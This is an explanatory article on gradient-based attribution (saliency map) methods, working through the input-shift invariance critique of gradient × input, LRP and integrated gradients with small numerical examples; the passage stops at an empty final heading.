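# Input-shift invariance and the signal-versus-distractor critique of gradient attribution

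## What do gradient-based attribution methods compute?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, and scores each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by how much it mattered to the output. Together, the scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map because researchers usually display it as a picture. Researchers hope that a doctor or an engineer can use the map to check what the model relied on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents attribution maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the scores are concentrated on a few pixels that look like lesions.

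Gradient-based methods derive these scores from the network's derivatives, or from a modified version of them. In 2017, overlapping teams at Google Brain and TU Berlin published two papers warning that many such scores can be misleading. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) showed that adding a constant to the inputs can change the map while the predictions stay the same, and proposed input invariance, a requirement that rules this out. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) argued that a model's weights mostly reflect how it cancels distractors, which are structured variation in the input that carries no information about the answer. Both arguments start from a single artificial neuron.

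### One neuron, two answers

A linear neuron computes

y = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weights w determine how strongly each input pushes the output up or down. The bias b is a constant that the neuron adds regardless of the inputs. The gradient is the list of derivatives ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rates at which the output y changes with each input. For a linear neuron, the gradient equals w whatever the input values.

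A deep network stacks layers of such neurons with a non-linear step between them, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is still a linear function of its input. Backpropagation computes the network's gradient from output to input, multiplying by the weights at each layer and, at each ReLU, by 1 if it was on or 0 if it was off.

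The oldest method here is the plain gradient:

Mᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

where f is the output under study, usually the score of one class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by analogy. In a linear model the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is, and near any given image a deep network is roughly linear, with the gradient in the role of the weights. They took absolute values, and for colour images kept the largest of the three channels.

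Gradient × input multiplies each of these derivatives by the value of the feature itself:

Rᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient and gradient × input rank two inputs differently. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) for every investor, so the second investment looks about ten times as important. For someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient × input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the ranking. The gradient depends only on the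 weights and measures how much an additional dollar in each investment would add to the predicted capital. The product also depends on the input values and measures how much each investment contributes to the predicted total of 115,000. Both scores are valid, but a heat map does not show which of the two it displays.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can hide pixels that matter to the network. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format codes black as 0, every pixel of the ball scores zero, even when the network recognised the picture by the ball.

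### Measuring from a reference point

Both scores also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, although the input clearly raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a reference point x′ (they call it the baseline), averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiplies by the distance:

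IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With x′ = 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The reference point x′ should represent the absence of signal, and for images Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image.

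Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes about it differently. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back layer by layer so that the total never changes. In their basic rule, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ sends neuron i in the layer below a share in proportion to what i had contributed:

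Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and the sum runs over the neurons that feed k. Strictly speaking, LRP is a set of constraints that many such rules satisfy. One common variant, ε-LRP, includes the bias in the denominator and adds a small number to it to avoid division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input if the network's only non-linearities are ReLUs and the small number is negligible.

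Deep Taylor decomposition tries to put rules like these on a firmer footing. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus slope times distance. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, expand around a root point x̃, an input at which the output is zero, so that only the slope terms remain to be shared out:

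Rᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x̃

Finding a good root for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so deep Taylor decomposition does one small decomposition per neuron and chains the results together.

A neuron has many roots, and the attributions depend heavily on which one is used. For the investment neuron, zero is a root, and using it attributes 105,000 to the first investment and 10,000 to the second. Using the root nearest to the actual input instead divides the output in proportion to the squared weights, so the first investment gets about 1,250 and the second about 113,750. That nearest root contains a negative second investment. If the method admits only inputs of zero or more, another of the rules from Montavon and colleagues applies, and the attributions are again 105,000 and 10,000.

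### Altering the backward pass

DeConvNet had another purpose. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what in an image had set off a particular neuron deep in the network, so they ran the network's operations in reverse, from that neuron down to the pixels. Guided Backprop, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, is a modification of the same idea. Both differ from the ordinary gradient in what they do at a ReLU. Suppose the ReLU received z on the forward pass, and the value R arrives from above on the way back. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out what each method passes down:

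- plain gradient: 1[z > 0] · R
- DeConvNet: ReLU(R)
- Guided Backprop: ReLU(1[z > 0] · R)

The symbol 1[z > 0] equals 1 if z was positive and 0 otherwise. If z was 2 and R is −3, the gradient passes on −3 and the other two pass on 0. If z was −1 and R is 3, only DeConvNet passes on the 3.

Guided Backprop blocks negative values because they belong to neurons that lower the activation under study, and the resulting pictures are sharper. But as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged, neither method computes a true gradient, and evidence against a prediction can be missing from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and raising x₂ lowers it. Both methods give x₂ a score of zero because the value passed back to its ReLU is negative.

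SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that the derivative for a single pixel can differ sharply between two images that look identical to people, which makes its value at any one image somewhat arbitrary. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. M can be any gradient-based map, so SmoothGrad is a wrapper around other methods.

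### Function, signal and attribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues sorted these methods into three groups by what they try to show, although by 2017 people were comparing them as if they all showed the same thing. Function methods show the operation that the model applies to its input, which for a linear neuron means the weights. Signal methods look for the part of the input that the model detected. Attribution methods, in this narrower sense of the word, divide the output among the inputs. The other 2017 paper uses nearly the same grouping.

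On the investment neuron, the methods give only three different answers between them:

| Method | First investment | Second investment | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.05 | 10 | function |
| DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | 1.05 | 10 | signal |
| Gradient × input | 105,000 | 10,000 | attribution |
| Integrated gradients, reference point zero | 105,000 | 10,000 | attribution |
| LRP, basic rule | 105,000 | 10,000 | attribution |
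| Deep Taylor, nearest root | about 1,250 | about 113,750 | attribution |

The second row is a problem for the signal family. A linear neuron has no ReLU for DeConvNet and Guided Backprop to alter, so both methods reduce to the gradient and return the weights, which are what a function method is supposed to show.

Finding which part of the input varies with the answer requires data as well as the network's weights. In particular, it requires covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Covariance is the average, across examples, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. None of the methods in the table uses covariance. They use only the network, one input and, at most, a reference point.

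### Axioms in place of a ground truth

There is no ground truth for checking which attribution map of a deep network is right. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues write that a ground truth would require full knowledge of how the model reaches its decision, which is what the map was meant to supply. Smilkov and colleagues therefore judged their maps by eye.

Numerical tests of attribution methods are hard to interpret. One test scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's output falls, but the output may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the score lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may legitimately use pixels outside the box, such as the leaf a butterfly is sitting on. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no test they could think of could distinguish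 a bad method from a bad model or from a side effect of altering the data. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have for every network.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the reference point:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

If the output at the reference point is zero, completeness means that the scores add up to the output itself. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition use this form and call it conservation. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by construction, but the plain gradient does not. Its two scores for the investor add up to 11.05, while the output is 115,000. Completeness alone is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues pointed out that a method could satisfy it by spreading the output evenly over all the pixels, or by assigning all of it to the first pixel.

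Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Any method that uses only the input and the gradient of the whole function has this property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad as a method that satisfies it and LRP as one that does not. The standard counterexample pairs the network f above with g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The two networks agree on every input, and both output 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. At that point, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The basic LRP rule gives the same values for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

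The discrepancy comes from the bias, which is in a different place in each network. If the rule assigns the bias its own share of relevance, as ε-LRP does, LRP gives both networks the same input scores, 3 and −1. But these scores sum to 2 while the output is 1, so completeness over the inputs no longer holds.

Trade-offs like this one remain. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every attribution method depends on assumptions, so asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues had earlier tried another way to deal with the lack of known correct attributions. They generated data for a linear model so that they knew which part of each input carried the information, then checked whether the methods could find it.

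## How can adding a constant to the input change the explanation but not the prediction?

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues proposed another axiom, input invariance. It requires an attribution method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input, so a transformation that does not affect the model should not change the saliency map.

Kindermans and colleagues tested input-shift invariance with an ordinary step of data preparation. A grey-scale image file can code black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Both files show the same picture, but every value in the second is 1 lower than in the first. A network can classify the picture equally well from either file, yet several popular attribution methods produce different maps for the two. The researchers also showed that deliberately choosing the added constant can make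 a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a handwritten digit.

Kindermans and colleagues put the paper online on 2 November 2017 and presented it that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). In 2019 they republished it as a chapter of the book *Explainable AI*. They thanked Montavon, Sundararajan and Taly, among others, for feedback. These three had helped to devise deep Taylor decomposition and integrated gradients, two of the methods the paper criticizes.

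### Building the second network

Take a trained network, network 1, and look at one neuron in its first layer. Before its ReLU, the neuron computes

z = w·x + b

Now add a constant vector m to every input in the dataset, so that x becomes x + m. The vector is constant in the sense that every image receives the same m, though m may differ from pixel to pixel. If the unchanged neuron received the shifted input, it would compute w·x + w·m + b, and the extra term w·m could change the prediction. Network 2 therefore keeps all the weights of network 1 and subtracts the extra term from the bias:

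b′ = b − w·m

z′ = w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b = z

Every neuron in the first layer needs its own correction because each has its own weights. With these corrections, the ReLUs receive the same values as in network 1 and the same ones switch on, so the later layers need no changes. Therefore f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x, and network 2 can be calculated directly from network 1 without training.

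The two networks also have the same gradients, because a small change to one pixel passes through the same weights in both and has the same effect on every later layer.

Suppose a neuron has weights w = (2, −1), bias b = 0 and input x = (0.5, 0.2). Its output is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and gradient × input gives scores of (1.0, −0.2). Subtracting 1 from both inputs gives (−0.5, −0.8), and changing the bias to 0 − (−2 + 1) = 1 compensates for the shift. The output is still −1.0 + 0.8 + 1 = 0.8, but gradient × input now gives (−1.0, 0.8). Both scores have changed sign, so the first input now seems to lower the output and the second seems to raise it.

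The difference between the two maps is easy to isolate. With g for the gradient and ⊙ for multiplication feature by feature, the scores in network 2 are

(x + m) ⊙ g = x ⊙ g + m ⊙ g

The last term is the shift multiplied by the gradient, here (−2, 1). It depends on how someone chose to encode the data, and it becomes part of the attribution map.

None of the older axioms rules this out. Completeness holds in both networks when measured from an input of zero. Network 1 outputs 0 there and network 2 outputs 1, so the scores should add up to 0.8 for network 1 and −0.2 for network 2, and they do. In effect, the shift has moved one unit of output from the inputs to the bias. Implementation invariance does not apply, because it concerns networks that agree on every input, and these two give different outputs for (0.5, 0.2), with network 1 returning 0.8 and network 2 returning 1.8.

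One could try to restore the missing unit by treating the bias as an extra input with its own score. In reviews of another paper for NeurIPS (2019), a referee listed several earlier works that had done this. In an example from one of these works, gradient × input assigns slightly more than 10 to the only real input and −10 to the bias, for an output barely above zero. In the two-input example, a bias score of 1.0 brings the total in network 2 back to 0.8. However, the scores of the two real inputs still have the wrong signs compared with network 1, and a heat map displays those scores.

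### Which methods pass

The two-input neuron is enough to distinguish most of the methods. In the table, "black" means the lowest value in the data, which is 0 before the shift and −1 after it.

| Method | Scores in network 1 | Scores in network 2 | Same map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | yes |
| Guided Backprop | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | yes |
| Gradient × input | (1.0, −0.2) | (−1.0, 0.8) | no |
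| LRP, basic rule | (1.0, −0.2) | (4.0, −3.2) | no |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | (1.0, −0.2) | (−1.0, 0.8) | no |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | (1.0, −0.2) | (1.0, −0.2) | yes |

The plain gradient passes because the construction does not change it. Guided Backprop passes for nearly the same reason. Its backward signal depends on the weights and on which ReLUs were active, and both are identical in the two networks. The same argument applies to DeConvNet, although Kindermans and colleagues did not test it.

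PatternNet, the signal method that Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues proposed earlier in 2017, also passes in their comparison. It replaces the weights in the backward pass with patterns estimated from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output. Covariance depends only on deviations from the mean, so it stays the same when adding a constant to every example shifts each value and the mean by the same amount.

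LRP also fails, though less obviously than gradient × input. In network 2 the two inputs contribute −1.0 and 0.8, which sum to −0.2, and the neuron has 0.8 of relevance to distribute. The basic rule divides each contribution by the sum and multiplies by the relevance, so the inputs receive 4.0 and −3.2. These scores have the same signs as in network 1, but the first is four times as large and the second sixteen times. The scores grow without limit as a shift brings the sum of the contributions closer to zero. If the rule includes the bias in the denominator, as ε-LRP does, the denominator becomes 0.8 and the scores are −1.0 and 0.8, the same as for gradient × input, so this version also fails.

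In a deep network, all of LRP's error comes from the final step of the backward pass, where the rule divides the first hidden layer's relevance among the pixels. This is the only step that uses the pixel values. The hidden activations are the same in both networks, so the relevance that reaches the first hidden layer is the same too.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on the reference point. If the reference point stays at zero while the data move, the method multiplies the averaged gradient by x + m instead of x. In a non-linear network the average changes too, because the straight line from the reference point to the input now starts at a different point relative to the data. For example, a vector of zeros is a black image when pixels are encoded from 0 to 1, but a white image when they are encoded from −1 to 0.

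Kindermans and colleagues also tried a black image as the reference point, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset. They looked up this value after the shift, so the reference point moved with the data. The distance between the input and the reference point therefore stayed the same, and so did the map.

Whether deep Taylor decomposition passes also depends on its root point. With a root point of zero, it reduces to the basic LRP rule and fails. PatternAttribution, the companion to PatternNet, is a version of deep Taylor decomposition that takes its root point from the estimated patterns, and Kindermans and colleagues report that it passes. They again reason that covariance ignores constants. This argument holds exactly for a linear neuron but does not automatically extend to the separate estimate that the method uses for ReLU neurons.

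SmoothGrad's response to the shift depends on the underlying method. If that method gives matching maps for every noisy copy of the input, their averages also match. If it adds m ⊙ g to each map, averaging leaves the shift multiplied by the average gradient, because the shift is the same in every copy. In experiments by Kindermans and colleagues, SmoothGrad was invariant to the shift when applied to the gradient and signal methods, PatternAttribution, or integrated gradients with a black reference point. It was not invariant when applied to gradient × input, LRP, or integrated gradients with a zero reference point.

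### The comparison on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether the effect was visible in practice on MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Network 1 was a multi-layer perceptron, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below, although the paper calls it a convolutional network at one point. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each and was trained for ten passes through the data, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Network 2 received the same images with values from −1 to 0. The two networks' outputs are identical, so both had the same accuracy, 98.3 per cent.

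The team then compared the two networks' maps. The gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, and integrated gradients with a black reference point produced identical maps for the two encodings. Gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero reference point produced different maps.

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so any pixel with value 0 scores zero. An MNIST image is a light digit on a black background. When black is 0, the whole background scores zero and only the digit can receive a nonzero score. When black is −1 and white is 0, the fully white pixels in the middle of each stroke score zero, and each black background pixel receives its gradient with the sign reversed. Someone comparing the two maps could conclude that one network relies on the strokes and the other on the empty space around them, even though both perform the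 same calculation. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed this problem within a single encoding, in their example of a black ball that scores zero if black is 0. The two-network comparison shows that the encoding alone determines which pixels are forced to zero.

### The checkerboard and the cat

Integrated gradients with a black reference point gives the same map after a uniform shift because the lowest pixel value falls by the same amount as every other value. This no longer holds when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box to every MNIST image and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the checkered pattern appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either reference point. It did not appear in PatternAttribution's map.

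The two-input neuron again makes the cause visible. Lower only the first input by 1, so that x = (−0.5, 0.2) and the bias is 2. The output is still 0.8. If both inputs originally ranged from 0 to 1, the lowest value anywhere in the data is now −1, and the uniform black reference point is (−1, −1). Integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for the first input and −1 × 1.2 = −1.2 for the second, where network 1 gave 1.0 and −0.2. The second input did not move at all, but its score is six times as large because its reference value moved without it. (A reference point chosen separately for each input would have followed the shift.)

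Subtracting the average training image, pixel by pixel, is a common way to prepare image data, and it shifts the input by an amount that varies across the image.

With the cat, the aim was to dictate the content of a map. Suppose someone wants gradient × input to return a particular picture ŝ for a particular image x. The shifted image has to satisfy (x + m) ⊙ g = ŝ, and solving for the shift gives

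m = ŝ ÷ g − x

with the division carried out pixel by pixel. For the two-input neuron, suppose that the desired map is (0, 3), which gives the first input no credit at all. The formula yields m = (−0.5, −3.2), so the shifted input is (0, −3) and the corrected bias is −2.2. The output is 0 + 3 − 2.2 = 0.8, and gradient × input returns (0, 3) as ordered. Any other pair of numbers would have worked just as well, provided that no derivative is zero.

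For ŝ, Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat. They limited every entry of m to the range from −0.3 to 0.3 so that the map would show the digit as well as the cat. The limit makes the map match ŝ less closely. In the two-input example, it reduces the shift to (−0.3, −0.3) and the scores become (0.4, 0.1), which is much closer to the original (1.0, −0.2) than to the desired (0, 3), although the second score still changes sign. Even with the limit, the cat was clearly visible in the explanation of the MNIST digit. The formula was designed for gradient × input, but the cat also appeared in the maps of LRP and of integrated gradients with a zero or a black reference point. PatternAttribution was again unaffected.

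Unlike the better-known adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool a fixed network, this experiment leaves the network's predictions unchanged and requires control of both the data preparation and the first-layer biases. A company that supplies a model together with its explanations has that control. Anyone who writes the code that loads the images also has it and could introduce a shift by accident, although an accidental shift would be unlikely to contain a recognizable picture such as a cat.

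Anyone looking at the map would notice the cat immediately. Kindermans and colleagues worried more about audio and language models, where nobody can check by eye whether the highlighted inputs make sense. It is unclear how anyone would detect a manipulated map in those applications, or an innocent mistake with the same effect. These are also the applications where people most need the explanation to understand the data.

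### How much the experiments add to the algebra

The experiments are small, with one modest network and one dataset of digits, and Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps by eye rather than measuring how much they differed. The paper also uses photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with VGG16, a much deeper classifier, but it doesn't shift the data there. Those examples show that integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition each produce visibly different maps of the same photograph when the reference point changes.

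The small scale of the MNIST experiment hardly matters for the methods that fail. The term m ⊙ g follows from two lines of algebra whatever the size of the network, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a method violates a requirement. MNIST adds only that the violation is large enough to see. Scale hardly matters for the gradient and Guided Backprop either, since their invariance also follows from their construction. The visual evidence matters mainly for PatternAttribution, because it estimates its patterns from data with a different formula for ReLU neurons. That evidence is limited, since two maps that look the same may still differ slightly.

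Using a perceptron matters more when the shift is a cat image than when it is a change of encoding. A convolutional layer, the usual first layer of an image classifier, slides one small filter across the image and adds the same bias at every position. A uniform shift changes the filter's output by the same amount everywhere, except near the edges if the layer pads the image with zeros, so one correction to the shared bias cancels it. A cat or a checkerboard generally changes the output by different amounts at different positions, which a shared bias cannot cancel. Repeating the experiment exactly on such a network would require either a separate bias for each position or an initial step that subtracts m and is counted as part of the model.

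A more serious limit is that Kindermans and colleagues tested only the addition of a constant. They acknowledge this and add that the gradient and signal methods are invariant only as long as the two networks have identical weights. Rescaling the data changes the weights, and it reverses several of their conclusions about which methods are invariant. If we double the first input of the example and halve its weight, so that x = (1.0, 0.2) and w = (1, −1), the output is still 0.8. Gradient × input still gives (1.0, −0.2), as do the basic LRP rule and integrated gradients with a zero reference point. But the plain gradient changes from (2, −1) to (1, −1). The first input looked twice as important as the second, and now they look equally important. The gradient would therefore have failed if the paper had tested only rescaling. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is a rescaling of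 this kind, and it is at least as common as adding a constant.

The axiom's wording does not settle which transformations it should cover. If a classifier recognises a digit anywhere in the frame, moving the digit three pixels to the left does not change the prediction, but the map should move with the digit. The requirement to "mirror the sensitivity of the model" is loose enough to allow this. The experiments apply it as a requirement to "produce identical maps", which suits a constant shift because every pixel keeps its place and meaning.

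Passing the test is also weak evidence in a method's favour. Guided Backprop passes, although it can give a score of zero to an input that lowers the output. A method that scored every pixel 1 in every image would also pass, under any transformation that keeps the number of pixels the same. Kindermans and colleagues therefore describe input invariance as a prerequisite for reliable attribution. They still consider attribution maps valuable for gaining intuition about a network, but say that people who use the maps need to know about the failures.

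### Normalising the data first

The remedy they discuss is to undo the shift by normalising the data before computing the attribution. The simplest version subtracts the dataset mean from every input and corrects the biases to match. A constant shift moves the mean by the same constant, so both encodings give the same normalised inputs and therefore the same maps.

In the two-input example, suppose that the mean of each input is 0.4 in the original data and −0.6 after the shift. Subtracting the mean gives (0.1, −0.2) in both cases, the bias becomes 0.4, and the output is still 0.8. Gradient × input now gives (0.2, 0.2) for both networks. The map no longer depends on the encoding, but it differs from both earlier maps of the same prediction, (1.0, −0.2) and (−1.0, 0.8). The two attributions had opposite signs in each of those maps and are now equal, because subtracting the mean measures the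 inputs from the average image instead of from zero.

Kindermans and colleagues did not regard normalisation as a general solution, because it has to match the transformation and they expected other transformations to defeat it. They also did not think it was enough to have a conventional reference point for each type of data. Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text, but the black image had just failed with the checkerboard, and nobody can judge by looking whether a vector of zeros in a text model represents an absence of information. Kindermans and colleagues called for research into reference points that would be reliable without a separate fix for every case.

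## Is the method at fault, or the choice of reference point?

The two networks in the shift experiment give matching predictions, but they are different functions. Network 2 expects its images in the new encoding, so f₂(u) = f₁(u − m) for any input u. In the MNIST comparison, an all-zero input is a black image for network 1 and a white image for network 2. Running integrated gradients from zero therefore compares the digit with a different image in each network, and there is no reason why the two maps should agree. A defender of the method can argue that Kindermans and colleagues changed this comparison when they changed the encoding.

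### Moving the reference point with the data

To test this reply, shift the reference point by the same m as the data. The input to network 2 is then x + m and the reference point is x′ + m. The distance between them has not changed:

(xᵢ + mᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + mᵢ) = xᵢ − x′ᵢ

The line between them runs through the points x′ + m + α(x − x′). At each of these points, the gradient of f₂ equals the gradient of f₁ at x′ + α(x − x′), because f₂ subtracts m before doing anything else. Substituting both facts into the formula for integrated gradients gives

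IGᵢ(f₂; x + m, x′ + m) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f₁(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα = IGᵢ(f₁; x, x′)

The two maps are identical when the reference point shifts with the input. This holds even if the shift m varies between pixels, so it covers the checkerboard and the cat. In the two-input example, lowering only the first input by 1 moves the reference point from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). Integrated gradients then gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, as in network 1. For the checkerboard experiment, the matching reference point is a black image with the checkered box added to it. This image doesn't look blank to a person, but network 2 processes it exactly as network 1 processes a black image.

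The same reasoning rescues one version of LRP. Montavon and colleagues have a rule for pixels, whose values lie between a known minimum lᵢ and maximum hᵢ. A neuron with relevance R gives input i the share

Rᵢ = R · cᵢ / Σₕ cₕ, where cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢ⁺lᵢ − wᵢ⁻hᵢ

Here wᵢ⁺ = max(wᵢ, 0) and wᵢ⁻ = min(wᵢ, 0). Adding mᵢ to the pixel and to both of its bounds changes cᵢ by mᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁺ − wᵢ⁻), which is zero. With bounds of 0 and 1, the neuron with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.2) gets scores of about (0.44, 0.36). Shifting both the input and the bounds by −1 leaves these scores unchanged, but shifting only the input changes them to (−1.0, 1.8).

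Each pixel's bounds have to shift with that pixel. Suppose a shift lowers only the second input, and the user takes one minimum and one maximum, −1 and 1, for the whole dataset. The scores are then 0.5 and 0.3. With the correct bounds, LRP gives the same map in both networks, because only its last step uses the pixel values. Kindermans and colleagues tested LRP only with a root point of zero.

### Who knows which input is neutral?

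The identity helps only someone who knows m, or who knows which input the network should treat as blank. A person who downloads a trained network cannot work this out from the first layer, because a bias that compensates for a shift looks like any other bias. Kindermans and colleagues noted that their discussion of images assumed known preprocessing. They gave no figures on how often preprocessing is undocumented, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in practice. They also warned that normalising the data first helps only against the kinds of shift that somebody has anticipated.

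The identity also holds for every reference point x′, good or bad. We can use it to carry a reference point over to the second network, but not to choose between black, white and the average image within a single encoding.

The reply therefore successfully defends integrated gradients as a mathematical method, but not the common practice of using zero as its reference point. It is a weaker defense of gradient × input, whose reference point is always zero. With that method, the choice of input encoding determines what the input is compared with.

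### What the biases contribute

Gradient × input also leaves out part of the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into two sums:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

The output of a ReLU network equals the sum of gradient × input over its inputs plus a corresponding sum over all its biases. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the result also holds for networks with biases if the sum includes those extra inputs.

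In the two-input example, the bias term is exactly the 1.0 that the input scores lost in the shift.

The changes in the input and bias scores also cancel in a deep network. A shift changes the bias of first-layer neuron k by −wₖ·m and leaves later biases unchanged. If δₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to that first-layer bias, the total bias score changes by −Σₖ δₖ(wₖ·m). Since Σₖ δₖwₖ is the gradient g with respect to the input, this change equals −m·g, which offsets the total increase of m·g in the input scores.

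Gradient × input can omit a large amount. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with running averages from training, and these averages act as additional biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Srinivas and Fleuret also proposed reporting the bias terms instead of choosing a reference point. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where integrated gradients attributed the whole output to the input, the full-gradient decomposition attributes 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the input. This avoids the reference point, but the result still depends on the encoding, since the bias term in the two-input example goes from 0 to 1. FullGrad, their heat map for convolutional networks, has the same weakness. It includes gradient × input as one of its terms and takes absolute values before adding the terms, so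 opposite changes in the inputs and the biases do not cancel.

Srinivas and Fleuret used the decomposition to argue that the problem is unavoidable for any map with one score per input. They considered two requirements. Weak dependence means that within a region where the network is linear, the map depends only on that region's weights and bias. Completeness, as they define it, means that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and one bias, but the map has only D scores. Two different functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover both outputs from it. (Going from this count to a shared map requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, an assumption they don't state in the proof.) The conflict disappears in networks without biases.

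On this account, the plain gradient fails completeness, and integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition fail weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret read the 2017 shift result as an instance of the same conflict, because Kindermans and colleagues tested methods built for completeness against something close to weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the failure of weak dependence with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both variables are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a reference point of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the two variables reverses, although the same linear function applies at all three points.

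Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. The scores correctly divide up the change from (0, 0), and part of that change happened where x₂ had the larger weight. But they will mislead a user who wants to know what the network is sensitive to at the current input. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) responds to the objection by drawing reference points near the input, which keeps more of the path close to that input.

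### Choosing a reference point

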